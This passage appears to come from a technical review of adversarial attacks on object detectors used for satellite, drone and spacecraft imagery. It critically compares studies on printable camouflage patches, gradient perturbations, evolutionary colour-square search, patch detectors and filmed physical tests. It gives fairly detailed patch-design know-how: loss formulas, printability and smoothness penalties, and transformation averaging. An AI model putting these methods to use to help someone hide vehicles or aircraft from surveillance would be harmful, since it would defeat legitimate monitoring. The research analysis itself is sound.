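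The average confidence can be low even when the detector finds some of the aircraft. The benchmark treated an aircraft as unrecognised if its confidence was below 0.2. If those aircraft count as zero, an average of 0.198 could mean that YOLOv5x found four or five of the 18 with a confidence of about 0.8. A 1:400 scale scene on the ground also lacks the long path through the atmosphere, so these scores are weak evidence of how detectors would perform on a real airfield seen from orbit.

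### Newer detectors and ordinary disturbances

The newest YOLO in that benchmark was version 5. Later work covers newer designs, but much of it uses ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn (2025) attacked twelve transformer detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The attack learns which regions of each image are most vulnerable and concentrates the perturbation there. Yahn reports an improvement of up to 30.6% over similar attacks that don't map these regions. The newer architecture is still vulnerable, but a COCO photograph usually contains a few large objects, while a satellite tile may contain dozens of tiny ones.

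Recent papers disagree about how well attacks transfer between detectors. *FFA* (2024), which deals with overhead images, argues that most attacks start from one detector's predictions and so miss the weaknesses that detectors share. It proposes changing the detector's internal features for the objects instead. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports strong transfer for an attack aimed at the boxes. Images altered to fool YOLOv8x, a large and fairly recent model, transferred best to other detectors, including two-stage ones, which first propose regions and then classify them.

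The most recent figures come from *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), which tested patches on drone images of vehicles, using detectors that combine visible and infrared images. By a strict measure of success, a patch designed on YOLOv8 succeeded 90.6% of the time against C2Former and 59.3% against COMO. Three common defences reduced the success rate against YOLOv8 from 78.4% to between 52.1% and 74.5%. The most effective was adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. Patches can therefore transfer well between current models, but success rates varied by about 30 percentage points even among three detectors tested on the same images.

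*Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (Bouhlal and Brust, 2026) comes closest to testing an object detector on satellite images and the kind of hardware now in orbit, though its model marks the pixels that belong to ships instead of drawing boxes around them. The model ran on a Jetson board, from the same product line as the processors on Planet's Pelican satellites. In one example, FGSM with an ε of 0.02 stopped the model from marking a ship properly.

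The main aim was to recognise attacked images, using measurements of the image, the model's behaviour and the board's temperature, power and memory use. Most of the useful information came from the image itself. The hardware readings were too noisy to help much, so operators probably can't rely on a satellite's power telemetry to detect this kind of attack.

Bouhlal and Brust also list blur, random noise and inverted brightness as "black-box attacks", but these are ordinary disturbances, not adversarial perturbations. Guisiano and colleagues (2024) confuse the terms in the same way in *Object Detection Models Sensitivity & Robustness to Satellite-Based Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the IGARSS remote-sensing conference. They tested how well YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the transformer RT-DETR detect compressors, tanks and wells in the Permian Basin, an American oil and gas region, under changes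 in resolution, noise, distortion, brightness and saturation. Such changes happen whenever an operator switches satellites or viewing angles. The study measures ordinary robustness, which matters a great deal in practice, but not what an attacker could do using the model's gradients.

A detector that withstands natural disturbances can still fail under adversarial attack. Mei and colleagues also tested their detectors with seven kinds of natural disturbance at five strengths. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 held up best, and rain, snow and fog did less harm than random noise or scattered black and white pixels. But against background patterns designed with full knowledge of the model, the smallest YOLOv5 detected no aircraft.

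### Cameras that look at other spacecraft

Researchers have tried some of the same attacks on vision systems for docking and landing. Thummala and colleagues simulated one using NASA's footage of the Perseverance rover landing on Mars. They took the frames recorded while the lander was choosing a safe spot and gave them to a classifier trained to recognise craters, which identified unsafe places with more than 50% confidence. They then inserted malware that added noise to each frame before it reached the classifier, which could no longer identify the craters.

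The malware added random noise by replacing each pixel value x with a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean x, which describes the random arrival of photons. For a pixel value of 100, the typical error is 10 levels, above the limit of 6 that Dai and colleagues set. Thummala and colleagues chose this noise for simplicity and mention FGSM as a less visible alternative. The simulation shows what malware between the camera and the model could do, but it is weak evidence about adversarial perturbations because the malware did not use the classifier to compute the noise. The camera was also pointed at the ground rather than at another spacecraft.

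In work on rendezvous, Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2022, *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems*) used computed perturbations to attack a network that estimates the position and orientation of an object in space. An attack based on numerical optimisation did better than iterated FGSM and a method that trains a second network to produce the perturbations. They also looked at defences and concluded that the model remained vulnerable.

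*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, in its 2025 published version, calls itself the first study of adversarial attacks on spacecraft pose estimation, although Khadka and colleagues published theirs in 2022. The researchers rendered images of the Jason-1 satellite as seen from a spacecraft approaching from 60 metres to 10 metres. Their network takes one image and returns three numbers for position and six for orientation. FGSM changes the pixels to increase a loss that combines the position and orientation errors. An example in the 2023 version uses an ε of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

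Unlike an object detector, this pose estimator outputs no boxes or objectness score. It always returns a position, so an attack succeeds by making that position wrong rather than by hiding the target. During docking, this could be worse than a missed detection because the guidance system might act on the false distance.

As a defence, the researchers calculated how much each part of the input contributed to the pose estimate, and trained a second network to recognise the unusual contributions that an attack produces. According to the study's summary, this network correctly told attacked images from clean ones 99.21% of the time on synthetic images and 96.29% on images from a laboratory set-up. These percentages don't measure how far the attack moved the estimated position.

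Even 96.29% accuracy might be too low for an alarm that runs on every frame. If the errors were spread evenly between clean and attacked images, about one clean image in 27 would trigger a false alarm. One of the simulated approaches has 2,500 images, so at that rate it would produce about 93 false alarms with no attacker present. An operator could require several alarms in a row before responding, but this would help less if errors on neighbouring frames are related, which they may well be.

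The laboratory images make the defence's result more convincing, but the attack still works by changing the camera's images. The study therefore leaves open whether paint or light on the target spacecraft could have the same effect.

### The need to write to the image

Gradient attacks are a good way to measure a model's sensitivity. If ten small steps can take a detector from 90% mAP to 3%, its accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to its worst-case behaviour. Developers can use these attacks to compare models and defences under the same limit, whether or not an attacker could carry them out.

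To use this method against a working system, an attacker needs write access to the image after it leaves the camera and before it reaches the detector. In a ground archive, an intruder could copy a scene, compute the perturbation elsewhere and put the altered file back before anyone analyses it. On a satellite, the attacker would have much less time and computing power. Ten steps on each of the 327 tiles in Goudemant and colleagues' average scene require 3,270 gradient calculations, and each takes roughly three times as much computation as running the detector once. The attack would therefore take about 30 times as much computation as running the detector on the whole scene.

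An intruder could avoid this by preparing one perturbation on the ground and adding it to every image. The perturbation would have to work on ships the intruder hasn't seen, at unknown positions and angles. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) points out that such attacks can be sensitive to an object's type, orientation, position and scale.

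A ship's owner with no access to the image file can't use these perturbations. They cover the whole image, including the open water, and Mei and colleagues note that cameras generally fail to pick up such faint changes from a real scene. The owner needs a pattern strong enough for a camera to record and small enough to fit on the deck.

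## Designing a pattern that can be printed

The attacker can't know exactly what angle, lighting or size a printed pattern will have in the image. Most patches against overhead detectors are based on a method that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 to hide people from surveillance cameras. Du and colleagues adapted it to cars seen from above.

### The optimisation loop

They began with the detector YOLOv3 and retrained it on 20,306 overhead images of cars. They then photographed a side street and a car park, ran the detector on the photographs, and listed the cars it found with an objectness of at least 0.5. The patch starts as random coloured pixels, and the software repeats five steps:

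1. Paste the current patch on or around the listed cars in a training image, at roughly the size the printed version would have.
2. Change the patch at random. The software varies its size, turns it by up to 20 degrees either way, shifts its brightness by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies its contrast by 0.8 to 1.2, and adds noise of up to 0.1.
3. Run the detector on the altered image and collect the objectness scores of all the boxes it proposes.
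4. Combine the highest of these scores with two penalties on the patch itself. The total is the loss.
5. Calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and change the pixels slightly to lower it.

As in FGSM, the detector's weights stay fixed. But instead of raising the detector's own training loss, the attacker writes a new loss and lowers it:

L = max objectness + δ · NPS + γ · TV

The weights are δ = 0.01 and γ = 2.5. The first term is the highest objectness score in the image. If it falls below the detector's threshold, every other score does too, and the detector returns no detections.

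The non-printability score (NPS) is the sum, over all pixels, of the distance between the pixel's colour and the nearest colour that a printer can produce. A pixel that the printer can match exactly adds nothing to the score. Suppose a pixel is pure red, (1, 0, 0) in red, green and blue, and the closest printable colour is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The distance is √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.24.

TV, the total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to blur together. The software compares each pixel p with the neighbour below it and the neighbour to its right, and adds up

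√((p − p below)² + (p − p right)²)

over the whole patch and all three colours. In a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, four pixels have both neighbours. These are the totals for one colour:

| Pattern | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 |
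| Chequerboard | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 4 × 0.85 = 3.39 |

The ramp and the chequerboard cover the same range of brightness, but the chequerboard's penalty is almost three times as large. The optimiser will therefore use sharp edges only where they lower the objectness score enough to outweigh the added penalty.

The published formula adds these differences up instead of averaging them, but the software can't be doing exactly that. The roof patch is 200 by 160 pixels in three colours, or 96,000 values. Differences of 0.01 would add up to 960, and the weight of 2.5 would raise that to 2,400, while the objectness score cannot exceed 1. The software presumably divides by the number of pixels. An average difference of 0.1 would then contribute 0.25, which is large enough to influence the pattern without outweighing the attack.

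### Averaging over many possible photographs

The random changes in step 2 are an example of expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of looking for the pattern that works best in one photograph, the attacker looks for the one with the lowest average loss over a whole distribution of possible changes:

minimise E[L(t(P))], with t drawn at random from T

Here P is the patch, t is one change, such as a turn of 8 degrees with slightly more light, and T is the range of changes the attacker expects. Suppose one pattern lowers objectness to 0.05 when the camera is exactly aligned but leaves it at 0.90 when the patch is turned by 10 degrees, and another gives 0.30 in both cases. If the two positions are equally likely, the averages are 0.48 and 0.30, so EOT selects the second pattern, although the first has the lowest single score.

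The choice of T shapes the pattern. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) used patches rotated through 360 degrees, because an aircraft can point in any direction in an overhead image. The finished patches consist mostly of circular shapes, which look much the same at any rotation.

EOT protects a pattern only against changes that the attacker has thought of and can simulate. To reduce the guesswork, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, used real satellite pictures of the same place on different days and looked for one patch that would work in all of them. Their dataset has a median of three pictures per place and a maximum of 41. They defined the patch in metres and scaled it by each picture's ground sampling distance, so a patch 6 metres wide covers 20 pixels at 30 cm and 12 pixels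 at 50 cm.

They attacked a classifier rather than a detector and never built the patch. They also assumed that the ground is flat and that each pixel shows only the patch or only the scene. The assumption about pixels is reasonable for a large patch but poor for a small one. In a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, 12 of the 16 pixels lie on the border, where a real sensor would mix the patch with its surroundings.

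Software usually pastes a clean patch into a photograph that has its own light and colour cast, so the optimiser works on an image that no camera would take. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) adjusts the patch to match the imaging conditions of the background. Its tests used computer-rendered scenes, where conditions are easy to control, so they don't show how well the match holds outdoors.

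Wang and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that researchers commonly apply EOT to aerial patches. They argued that moving these patches from software to the real world is fairly straightforward when the camera is overhead, because fewer objects block the view and the camera angle changes less.

### How much the design adds to a random pattern

Any sheet on a car's roof hides part of the car, so a fall in the detector's score doesn't show that the design works. Du and colleagues therefore also tested control patches, which are random patterns of the same size that have not been optimised.

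They measured the effect with the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). If a car has an objectness of s without the patch and s′ with it, its reduction is (s − s′)/s, and AORR is the average over all the cars the detector originally found. If one car falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and another from 0.8 to 0.6, the reductions are 0.67 and 0.25, and AORR is 0.46. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector still reports the second car, so AORR is not the share of cars the patch hides.

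In the side street, AORR was 0.712 for the designed roof patch and 0.290 for a random one. At these average reductions, a car with a starting score of 0.95 would end at 0.27 with the designed patch and 0.67 with the random one, so only the designed patch would hide it. For three strips around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, AORR was 0.814 with the designed pattern and 0.220 with a random one. In the car park, the designed roof patch reached 0.878, but the random patch reached more than half that, at 0.513. The team did not test the strips there because the cars were parked too close together.

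All these figures come from patches that software pasted into photographs. (When the team printed the patches and photographed them, the order reversed and the roof patch did better than the strips.)

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part for the same street with the same loss and weights. They added a layout with strips on only the two long sides of the car and also reported mAP. They took their table of photographed results from Du and colleagues, so their new evidence is entirely digital.

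| Pattern in the side street | AORR, Du and colleagues | AORR, Woo and Lee | mAP, Woo and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.2% |
| Roof, designed | 0.712 | 0.726 | 6.0% |
| Roof, random | 0.290 | 0.291 | 20.0% |
| Around the car, designed | 0.814 | 0.855 | 7.5% |
| Around the car, random | 0.220 | 0.207 | 27.3% |
| Two sides, designed | – | 0.674 | 10.9% |
| Two sides, random | – | 0.157 | 39.7% |

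The AORR values agree closely, which is good evidence that the method is reproducible. They are weaker evidence that it works on other streets or against other types of detector, because both studies tested the patches on the street they were designed for and against the same type of detector.

The designed patterns have a smaller advantage over random ones when measured by mAP. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns, and not simple covering or placement, cause most of the drop in performance. But in their results a random roof patch lowers mAP by 36.2 points, which is 72% of the 50.2-point drop from the designed patch. The share is 59% for the strips around the car and falls below half, to 37%, only for the strips on two sides. The designs are clearly better than random patterns by both measures, but someone who looked only at the roof patch's fall from 56.2% to 6.0% would greatly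 overestimate what the optimisation contributed.

Du and colleagues also found that simulating weather during the design lowered AORR. Woo and Lee used patches designed in that way to test the smoothness penalty, changing its weight γ for the strips around the car:

| Weight γ | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AORR | 0.332 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.535 | 0.472 |

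Removing the smoothness penalty more than halved the attack's effect in software, although one would expect the penalty to weaken a digital attack and help only after printing. The likely reason is that the software shrinks each strip, designed at 400 pixels long, to fit into an image only 256 pixels wide. Shrinking averages out fine detail, so an optimiser with no penalty may refine detail that never reaches the detector.

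At the other end of the range, with γ at 40, the strips were almost a single colour, yet their AORR of 0.472 was more than twice the 0.207 of the random strips. Random pixels blend into something close to grey when they shrink, and a grey strip changes the appearance of a road very little. Neither study used plain sheets in several bright colours, which would probably be a stricter control.

### Position and size

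Adhikari and colleagues compared five patch layouts for hiding aircraft from YOLOv2 in DOTA, the collection of aerial images that Mei and colleagues also used. They treated the detector's results on unpatched images as correct, so its average precision without patches is 100% by definition.

A patch a fifth as wide and tall as the aircraft's bounding box reduced average precision to 5.6%, but a random patch of that size reduced it to 52.3%. With a patch a tenth as wide and tall as the box, average precision was 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for a random patch. The larger patch hides aircraft better, but the smaller one is better evidence that the pattern itself has an effect. Splitting roughly the same area between two patches gave no improvement. When the larger patch was moved beside the aircraft, average precision was 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for a random patch in the same position.

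A patch also has to be used at the size it was designed for. When the team shrank the large patch to the small one's dimensions, it lowered average precision by only 23.6 points more than random noise did, compared with 56.2 points for the patch designed at that size.

It is hard to use one pattern for a whole airfield because aircraft vary in size. Lu, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* that a small patch has no effect on a large aircraft, while a large patch completely covers a small one. Their method, Patch-Noobj, adapts the patch to the size of the target.

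Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, scale the patch to the aircraft's bounding box in their method AP-PA (adaptive-patch-based physical attack). They fix the ratio r of the patch's area to the box's area, so a square patch has sides of √(r × box width × box height). If r is 0.06, a box of 60 by 40 pixels gets a patch 12 pixels wide, and a box of 30 by 20 gets one 6 pixels wide. A patch beside the aircraft also moves further away as the box gets taller.

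AP-PA also changes the first term of the loss, replacing the maximum objectness with the average over all the detections that remain after the detector removes duplicates. If an image shows ten aircraft, each optimisation step then uses all ten instead of only one. For patches on the aircraft, this usually helped. AP-PA lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN to 32.9%, compared with 46.9% for the method of Thys and colleagues. But on YOLOv5n the older method did better, lowering average precision to 77.2%, compared with 83.9% for AP-PA.

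The next table gives average precision for five of the ten detectors in the study, each attacked with a patch designed on that same detector. Average precision without patches is again 100%.

| Detector | Random patch on aircraft | Designed patch on aircraft | Designed patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
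| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

Adhikari and colleagues, who tested only YOLOv2, found that the patch worked better on the aircraft. YOLOv2 gave the same result here, but the patch worked better beside the aircraft on the other four detectors, sometimes by a wide margin. The best position seems to depend on the detector, and an outsider may not know which detector is in use.

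The last column has no control because Lian and colleagues reasoned that a patch beside the target doesn't cover any of it. The random strips around Du's cars cast doubt on this reasoning, since they didn't cover the cars either but still lowered mAP from 56.2% to 27.3%. Those strips were much larger relative to the car than a single patch is to an aircraft, and Adhikari's random patch beside the aircraft did almost no harm, so the missing control may not change much. But in Mei and colleagues' later scale-model photographs, patches beside the aircraft barely lowered the detectors' confidence.

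Filling the whole background worked far better in those photographs but required a very large print. Woo and Lee describe a 2025 method by another group that treats this as a trade-off between a background patch's strength and its area. The method looks for Pareto-efficient designs, which can't be made smaller without becoming weaker. If a 10 m² pattern and a 15 m² pattern hide equally many aircraft, the method discards the larger one. The attacker then chooses among the remaining designs based on how much material they can lay out.

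Other researchers have kept looking for one pattern that works at many sizes. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* uses drone pictures taken at heights of 25 to 120 metres and rescales the patch during design to match each image's recorded height. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, optimise a single patch over a continuous range of object sizes and report better concealment than earlier methods on three YOLO models. These methods help with targets of different sizes, but they can't restore detail that the camera doesn't record.

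### Plain squares and evolutionary search

Unlike the methods described so far, Guo and colleagues' ColorFD does not need the detector's gradients. It uses four plain squares per aircraft, which an attacker can cut from coloured paper, so the search needs no penalties for printability or smoothness.

The search uses differential evolution, which combines existing candidates to make new ones. Each candidate lists the position and colour of every square in the image. To score a candidate, the software pastes in the squares and runs the detector. For each aircraft, it takes the highest confidence among the boxes that still count as detecting it, or zero if there are none. The candidate's score is the sum of these values over all the aircraft, and lower is better.

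To improve candidate x, the software calculates a new list v from the best candidate so far and three others, a, b and c, chosen at random:

v = a + F · (best − x) + F · (b − c)

Suppose the red value of one square is 120 in x, 200 in the best candidate, and 100, 90 and 70 in a, b and c. If F is 0.5, the new red value is 100 + 40 + 10 = 150. The software mixes some of these new numbers with the old ones from x, tests the result, and keeps it if its score is lower.

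When an image contains several aircraft, a new candidate can hide one of them better and still have a worse total. To avoid losing that improvement, ColorFD tries copying only that aircraft's squares into the old candidate, and keeps the change if the total doesn't rise.

The software can also narrow the search before it starts. It slides small patches of colour over each aircraft, maps how far the detector's confidence drops at each position, and then confines the squares to the most sensitive regions. To avoid probing every aircraft, it can combine the maps from many similar ones and reuse the result.

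Guo and colleagues tested this on 407 aircraft in 100 images. The table gives the share of aircraft that each detector failed to report:

| | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Random noise patches | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| AP-PA | 69.5% | 59.0% | 89.4% |
| ColorFD, squares anywhere on the aircraft | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| ColorFD, squares in sensitive regions | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |

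The noise patches hid very few extra aircraft, so covering part of the target explains little of the effect. Confining the squares helped against the two YOLO detectors but not against Faster R-CNN. On a subset of 306 twin-engine jets, the shared map did best against Faster R-CNN, hiding 99.4% of them.

Guo and colleagues report the number of queries only in a graph, where the shared map needed far fewer than probing each aircraft. Images here contain four aircraft on average, so by the earlier estimate of roughly 6,000 queries per aircraft, an average image would take about 24,000. Probing for sensitive regions and copying squares between candidates add more queries.

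AP-PA and ColorFD have different aims, so the comparison between them doesn't show that an attacker who knows less can do better. AP-PA produces one pattern meant to work on any aircraft in any image, while ColorFD designs the squares separately for each aircraft in a particular image and measures success on that same image. ColorFD's search also doesn't average over random changes as EOT does. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in viewpoint, scale or camera position can weaken the attack, and that some aircraft needed several attempts. An attacker trying to fool a satellite would have to design the squares before the image is taken, and these success rates give little evidence of whether the squares would work in it.

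### Finding the patch instead of the object

A bright pattern on a car's roof might hide the car from a car detector but reveal it to a detector trained to find patches. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) tested this in two experiments, both using patches digitally pasted into images.

Van Etten put ten published patches, including some by Adhikari and colleagues, on satellite image tiles and trained a detector to find the patches. On 1,029 test images, the detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. It had trained on the same ten patches, so the result shows that known patches are easy to find but doesn't show whether unknown ones are.

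For the second experiment, Van Etten designed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images. Most were partly transparent, which was meant to make them less conspicuous. Van Etten then trained a new patch detector on ten of the patches and tested it on all 24. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch detector had an average F1 of 0.68 for finding the patches themselves.

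Van Etten summarises this by saying that patches are on average 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide. That is the relative increase from an F1 score of 0.55 for vehicles without patches to 0.68 for the patches, a gap of 0.13 points. But vehicles without patches were not easy to detect either. The patches were 79% more detectable than the vehicles under them, which scored 0.38.

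Nineteen of the 24 patches were easier to find than unpatched vehicles, but the patch detector almost completely missed two black-and-white ones, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. One of these two hid vehicles better than any other patch, lowering the F1 for vehicles to 0.25. Van Etten suspects that the patch detector missed them because they looked so different from the ten patches it had trained on. Adding black-and-white patches to the training set might fix this, but Van Etten did not try it. With these two excluded, the patch detector averaged 0.73 on patches it had never seen and 0.75 on those it had, so it generalises to patches of a similar style.

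Making a patch less conspicuous usually makes it weaker. In Van Etten's tests, larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find. Adhikari and colleagues added a penalty for strong colours to their loss function, and the resulting patch was much less effective than the colourful one of the same size. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for vehicle camouflage, with textures that are practical to apply hiding vehicles less well than unrestricted ones. Changing the vehicle's shape as well recovered most of the lost effectiveness. Software can make a patch partly transparent by blending it with the roof beneath, but a printed sheet is opaque, so the attacker would have to print a picture of the roof with the pattern already mixed in.

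A patch detector would be a useful second check for an operator, and an alarm would show an analyst where to look. Van Etten's scores probably overstate how well it would work in service, because the test images contained many patches. An operator might scan thousands of tiles without any, so false alarms would add up, as they would for the docking cameras. An attacker with a copy of the patch detector could also add its score to the loss and design a pattern that fools both networks. Van Etten did not test this attack.

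## Printed patterns photographed from above

A printed pattern has to survive steps that software can only imitate. The printer shifts the colours, someone has to put the sheet in the right place, and a camera then records it in whatever light there is. Five studies have tried this against detectors for overhead images:

| Study | Camera and height | Target | Print | Footage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
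| Du and colleagues, side street | Tenth-floor balcony, 40 m | Two cars | Roof sheet of 1.19 × 0.84 m, or three strips of 3.2 × 0.2 m | 4,699 frames with patches, 526 without | Objectness down 25% to 80% |
| Du and colleagues, car park | Drone, 60 m | Three cars | Roof sheet | 1,084 frames with patches, 1,042 without | Objectness down 25% to 79% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Drone, mostly 122 m (400 feet) | One jeep | Sheets of up to 1.22 × 1.22 m | 22 videos, frames not counted | No effect in any frame |
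| Lian and colleagues | Several angles and distances, all at model scale | Model aircraft | Patches scaled to the models | Example photographs | Effective on most of the models |
| Guo and colleagues | Fixed camera, distance not given | Four model aircraft | Squares of coloured paper | Example photographs | All four missed |
| Wang and colleagues | Overhead street camera, height not given | Cars, then three toy cars | One patch per roof | Not given | Confidence of 0.01 without a defence, 0.75 with one |

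None of the five papers reports a control test with a printed random pattern of the same size. The four that found an effect therefore don't show how much of it came from the design and how much from covering part of the target.

### Three cars, from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues filmed at the two sites they had designed their patches for. They printed the patches on coated paper and shot video at 25 frames per second, with and without them. They name the cameras that took the design images, a Canon EOS M50 and a DJI Zenmuse X7, but not the ones that shot the test videos.

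Two films of the same car never match frame for frame, because the light and the viewpoint shift a little. The team therefore couldn't calculate a reduction for each image, as AORR does, and used the objectness score ratio (OSR) instead:

OSR = mean objectness in frames with the patch ÷ mean objectness in frames without it

If a car averages 0.90 without a patch and 0.27 with one, its OSR is 0.30. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. The team filmed only eleven combinations of car, place and conditions because flying and staffing more tests would have cost too much.

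| Car and site | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Roof patch, moving | Strips around the car, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, side street | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
| White, side street | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Grey, car park | 0.509 | – | – | – |
| White, car park | 0.746 | – | – | – |
| Blue, car park | – | 0.208 | – | – |

The study's text puts the fall in objectness at 25% to 85%, but the lowest ratio, 0.197, is a fall of 80%.

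Whether a car disappears also depends on its starting score. Cars without patches scored above 0.9 in a published frame of the car park. If the white car started at 0.9, an OSR of 0.746 would lower its score to 0.67, so the detector would still report it at the usual threshold of 0.5. The grey car would drop from 0.9 to 0.46, just below the threshold. The blue car has by far the lowest OSR of the three, but the detector was already less confident about it before the attack.

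The frame counts make the evidence look larger than it is. At 25 frames per second, 4,699 frames are about three minutes of video and 526 frames are 21 seconds. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the footage is closer to eleven measurements on three cars than to thousands of separate tests.

Software closely predicted the strength of the roof patch in the side street. An AORR of 0.712 means that cars kept about 29% of their score on average, and on film they kept 20% to 34%. Software greatly overestimated the effect of the strips. It predicted that cars would keep about 19% of their score, but on film the grey car kept 43% and the white car 75%. The roof patch therefore lowered both cars' scores more than the strips did, although the strips had been more effective in software.

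Woo and Lee suggest that the reversal occurs because a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while small placement errors or a slight change of viewpoint alter how the strips line up with the car. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the width of the strips makes it plausible. The detector was trained on Cars Overhead With Context, whose pixels each cover 15 cm of ground. At that scale a strip is little more than one pixel wide, so a slight blur or shift would mix it with the road, while the roof patch would still cover about 8 by 6 pixels.

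Software also ranked the two sites in the wrong order, predicting a stronger effect in the car park, with an AORR of 0.878. In practice, the grey and white cars, which were parked in the sun at both sites, kept at least twice as much of their score in the car park as in the side street. The extra 20 metres of height may have contributed, but the surroundings, viewpoint and printed pattern also differed.

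### What a random sheet might have done

The team tested random patterns only in software. The next table shows how much of its score a car kept on average in the software tests, and how much the filmed cars kept with designed patches.

| Patch | Random, software | Designed, software | Designed, on film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 71% | 29% | 20% to 34% |
| Strips, side street | 78% | 19% | 43% and 75% |
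| Roof, car park | 49% | 12% | 21%, 51% and 75% |

In the side street, the printed roof patches did far better than a random sheet probably would have, but the white car's strips did only about as well as random strips in software. In the car park, the designed patches on the grey and white cars did no better than the random patch in software. These comparisons are rough because AORR averages over many cars, while OSR describes one car at a time.

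The effect of a random roof patch is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues pasted one onto cars in drone images of a car park, using a detector with the same design and basic training. Average confidence fell only from 0.78 to 0.66, so the cars kept about 85% of their score. The printed patches look more effective by comparison. The roof patches are standard A0 sheets, so printing a few random ones would have settled the question cheaply.

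### A reused table

Woo and Lee took their table of physical results from Du and colleagues, though it is easy to mistake for a replication. The caption cites the earlier study, all eleven OSR values are identical, and the frame totals, 5,225 for the side street and 2,126 for the car park, are the sums of the earlier counts.

The rest of the text is easy to misread because it describes the printing and filming as part of the study and mentions "three vehicles under our control". The abstract's OSR range for the roof patch, 0.197 to 0.343, leaves out the two weak results from the car park.

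*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites the study, alongside Hartnett and colleagues, as one of two that bear directly on its own physical test, and says the study found a large gap between digital and physical results. That gap is real, but it comes from the same three cars, so a review that counts both studies would count this evidence twice.

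### A jeep from 400 feet

Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep Wrangler as it drove through a harder setting, a property in the California desert with cabins, trees, building materials and other vehicles. Bright sun caused glare, the jeep threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle. All but one of the 22 videos are 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

Most of the footage was shot from 400 feet, the greatest height in any of the five studies. A brief search found no test in which a satellite photographed an adversarial pattern, though it could easily have missed one. A satellite at 500 km is about 4,100 times as far from the ground as this drone, but its telescope makes up for much of the difference.

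The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The other three were each trained further on one more type of image: satellite images (xView), aerial images of cars, or drone images of a military vehicle in the desert. For each version, the team designed one patch of 160 by 160 pixels and another of 320 by 320. Their method raises the detector's whole training loss, whereas Du and colleagues' method lowers objectness directly.

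The patches greatly reduced detection accuracy when applied in software. On the aerial car images, the larger patch lowered mAP from 0.45 to 0.00, while a random patch of the same size lowered it to 0.27. On the images of the military vehicle, the designed patch lowered mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, while the random one left it at 0.71.

But average recall on those last images, the ones most like the test site, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch did little to hide the vehicle, but it caused the detector to report many false ones.

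The team fixed printed patches to the jeep or laid them on the ground along its route, and ran all four detectors on the footage. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In a typical frame, the detector still found the jeep, though it labeled it a "haul truck", and detected nothing inside the patch. The result was the same with several sizes and kinds of paper and with one print on fabric.

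They then looked for the cause. Close-up phone photographs of two prints, one on A5 paper and one 4 feet wide, produced many false detections, while a photograph of a blank white wall produced none, so printing had not destroyed the patterns. A patch pasted into the desert footage with software also worked, so the background was not the cause. But in a phone photograph of the whole jeep with several patches attached, the detector found nothing inside them. This suggests that the patches failed because of their size in the image or the light on them.

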